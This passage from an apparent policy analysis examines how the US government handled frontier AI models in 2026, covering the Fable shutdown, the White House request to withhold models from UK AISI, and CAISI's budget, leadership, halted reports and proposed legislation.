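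Such a threat supplies the penalty that the voluntary agreements lack, but it encourages cooperation only if cooperating makes the government less likely to carry it out. Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer 300, and the chance of one is 20% if the developer doesn't share its models with the government. If sharing cuts the chance to 10%, it saves the developer 30 on average. If the chance stays at 20%, sharing saves nothing. If seeing a model makes officials more likely to become alarmed and the chance rises to 30%, sharing costs the developer 30 on average.

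Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, Nolan reports. The facts of the case only partly support him. Amazon raised the alarm after testing a model that was on public sale, so Anthropic couldn't have avoided it by withholding Fable from CAISI. Anthropic's immediate response was to promise the government more access. Still, other developers would have seen a company cooperate and lose its product anyway, and they might share only what they had to.

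The threat of government action also constrains developers less when they can't predict it. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. A company can adjust to a strict rule it knows in advance, but if it can't tell which discovery will lead to a shutdown, it may conclude that good relations with the White House will protect it better than good safeguards. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

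The shutdown also affected foreign users. In early June the European Union secured access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but lost it days later. European politicians took the shutdown as proof that they depend on systems a foreign government can switch off. In IT Pro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the software security firm Black Duck said that security managers had become wary of relying on models that can vanish from the market.

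### American models and the British testers

UK AISI was the next to lose access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that this raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models.

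Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official justified it by saying that American systems should be secure before partner countries receive the models, and called this American policy for "every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

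The request may explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but UK AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. Either American testers had finished with Astra in time, or the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

The official's reason has some merit, because a model that finds unknown flaws in American power grids is dangerous to share widely before the flaws are repaired, even with an ally. But the request concerned testers whose job is to find such dangers. Because the time before a launch is short, a rule that American agencies test first can also have nearly the same effect as a ban on UK AISI testing the model. If a developer finishes a model 30 days before release and American agencies take 25, UK AISI has five days left.

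The United States could also lose useful findings by excluding the British. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported others in confidence, so the reports don't fairly measure the two bodies' skill, but they show that the British tests weren't redundant. Chatham House had argued in July that denying allied safety institutes access to American models weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis.

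British officials played the matter down and said they were working closely with Washington. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give UK AISI early access. Reuters received no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026), so the evidence for the reversal is one newspaper's report. Even if the report is accurate, UK AISI has learned that its access depends on the US government's consent as well as the developer's.

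### CAISI's money, directors and reports

CAISI, the American body that was supposed to go first, is small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report from November. Transformer puts CAISI's total for 2026 at about $15 million, because it also has half of a $10 million loan to spend, and says that UK AISI has nearly six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The two budget ratios are consistent, since only Transformer's includes the loan.

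CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of the center. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was also the center's acting director.

CAISI's public work shrank over the same period. The White House had CAISI take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Press-release services still carry NIST's text, and no report suggests the agreements ended. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new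 executive order. The agencies completed the order's framework by August, but CAISI hadn't resumed publishing by November. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August.

The halt prevents the center from publishing critical reports, the strongest pressure it could apply by itself. Without such reports, customers and legislators depend on what the developer chooses to reveal, as they did when Anthropic relayed CAISI's opinion of Fable.

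Some of the pressure on CAISI came from rivalry inside the government. Unnamed officials told Hindustan Times reporters that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluations, and others resented an executive order that seemed to give CAISI's work to a new group. OpenAI sided with CAISI in private discussions and later publicly asked for more funding and support for it. A developer has good reason to want a competent tester with settled methods, because the alternative may be a decision by officials who haven't studied the model.

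Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the Fable decision. The center seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Fall received a briefing on its abilities, but the outcome depended on a contest among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the president. Kessler's testimony that the government relied on its own assessment suggests CAISI had a larger role. Both accounts could be partly true if CAISI supplied an evaluation and more senior officials gave it little weight.

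### Reporting to the White House

The three senior CAISSI officials due to move to the White House in October would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary. The arrangement may be looser than a formal transfer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices, as PBS News relayed in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

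Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to apply policy in the public's interest. Testers who found that a favoured company's new model could help someone attack a water system would report to officials who had promised not to slow the industry down. Testers might also face pressure to look again if they found nothing wrong with a model from a company the White House disliked. The removal of Burns gives this second worry some basis, though the White House's reasons for it aren't on the public record.

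Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support them on influence, since the center had technical skill but was in a part of the Commerce Department far from the president, and it apparently had little influence when officials decided about Fable. UK AISI's experience supports them too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer believes the institute has more influence across government than CAISI.

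The British example also suggests that an institute can be close to political leaders and still report publicly, because UK AISI kept publishing tests of named models throughout 2026. The American center gained closeness to political leaders but lost public reporting, and the promised money had not arrived by November. The worry about independence would be much weaker if the White House lifted the ban on reports and let the center publish findings that embarrassed the administration. As of November, the critics had the better evidence, because the publication halt and the removal of a director had already happened, while the benefits were still only hoped for.

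### Bills to give the center a basis in law

No statute defines CAISI's duties, so an administration can reorganise or abolish it without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's existing functions into law. The House Science Committee amended the bill in the last week of June. The bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million, still only about a quarter of the British institute's budget. Some members wanted more, but a House rule limited how much they could add. The bill also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST and needs further powers.

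A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million. It would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license independent organisations to audit frontier developers. A developer would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override some state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept, which nearly ended its chances in that Congress. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately.

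Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the smaller bill to let CAISI do its present work "a little bit better, and a little bit more." A secure legal basis might also help it recruit. But a law that only confirmed the center's current role wouldn't have changed much in June 2026. Lutnick could still have sent his letter without consulting CAISI, and officials could still have blocked its reports unless the law required publication. To prevent a repeat of the Fable case, Congress would have to decide who may withdraw a model from sale, what evidence they need and how a developer can appeal.
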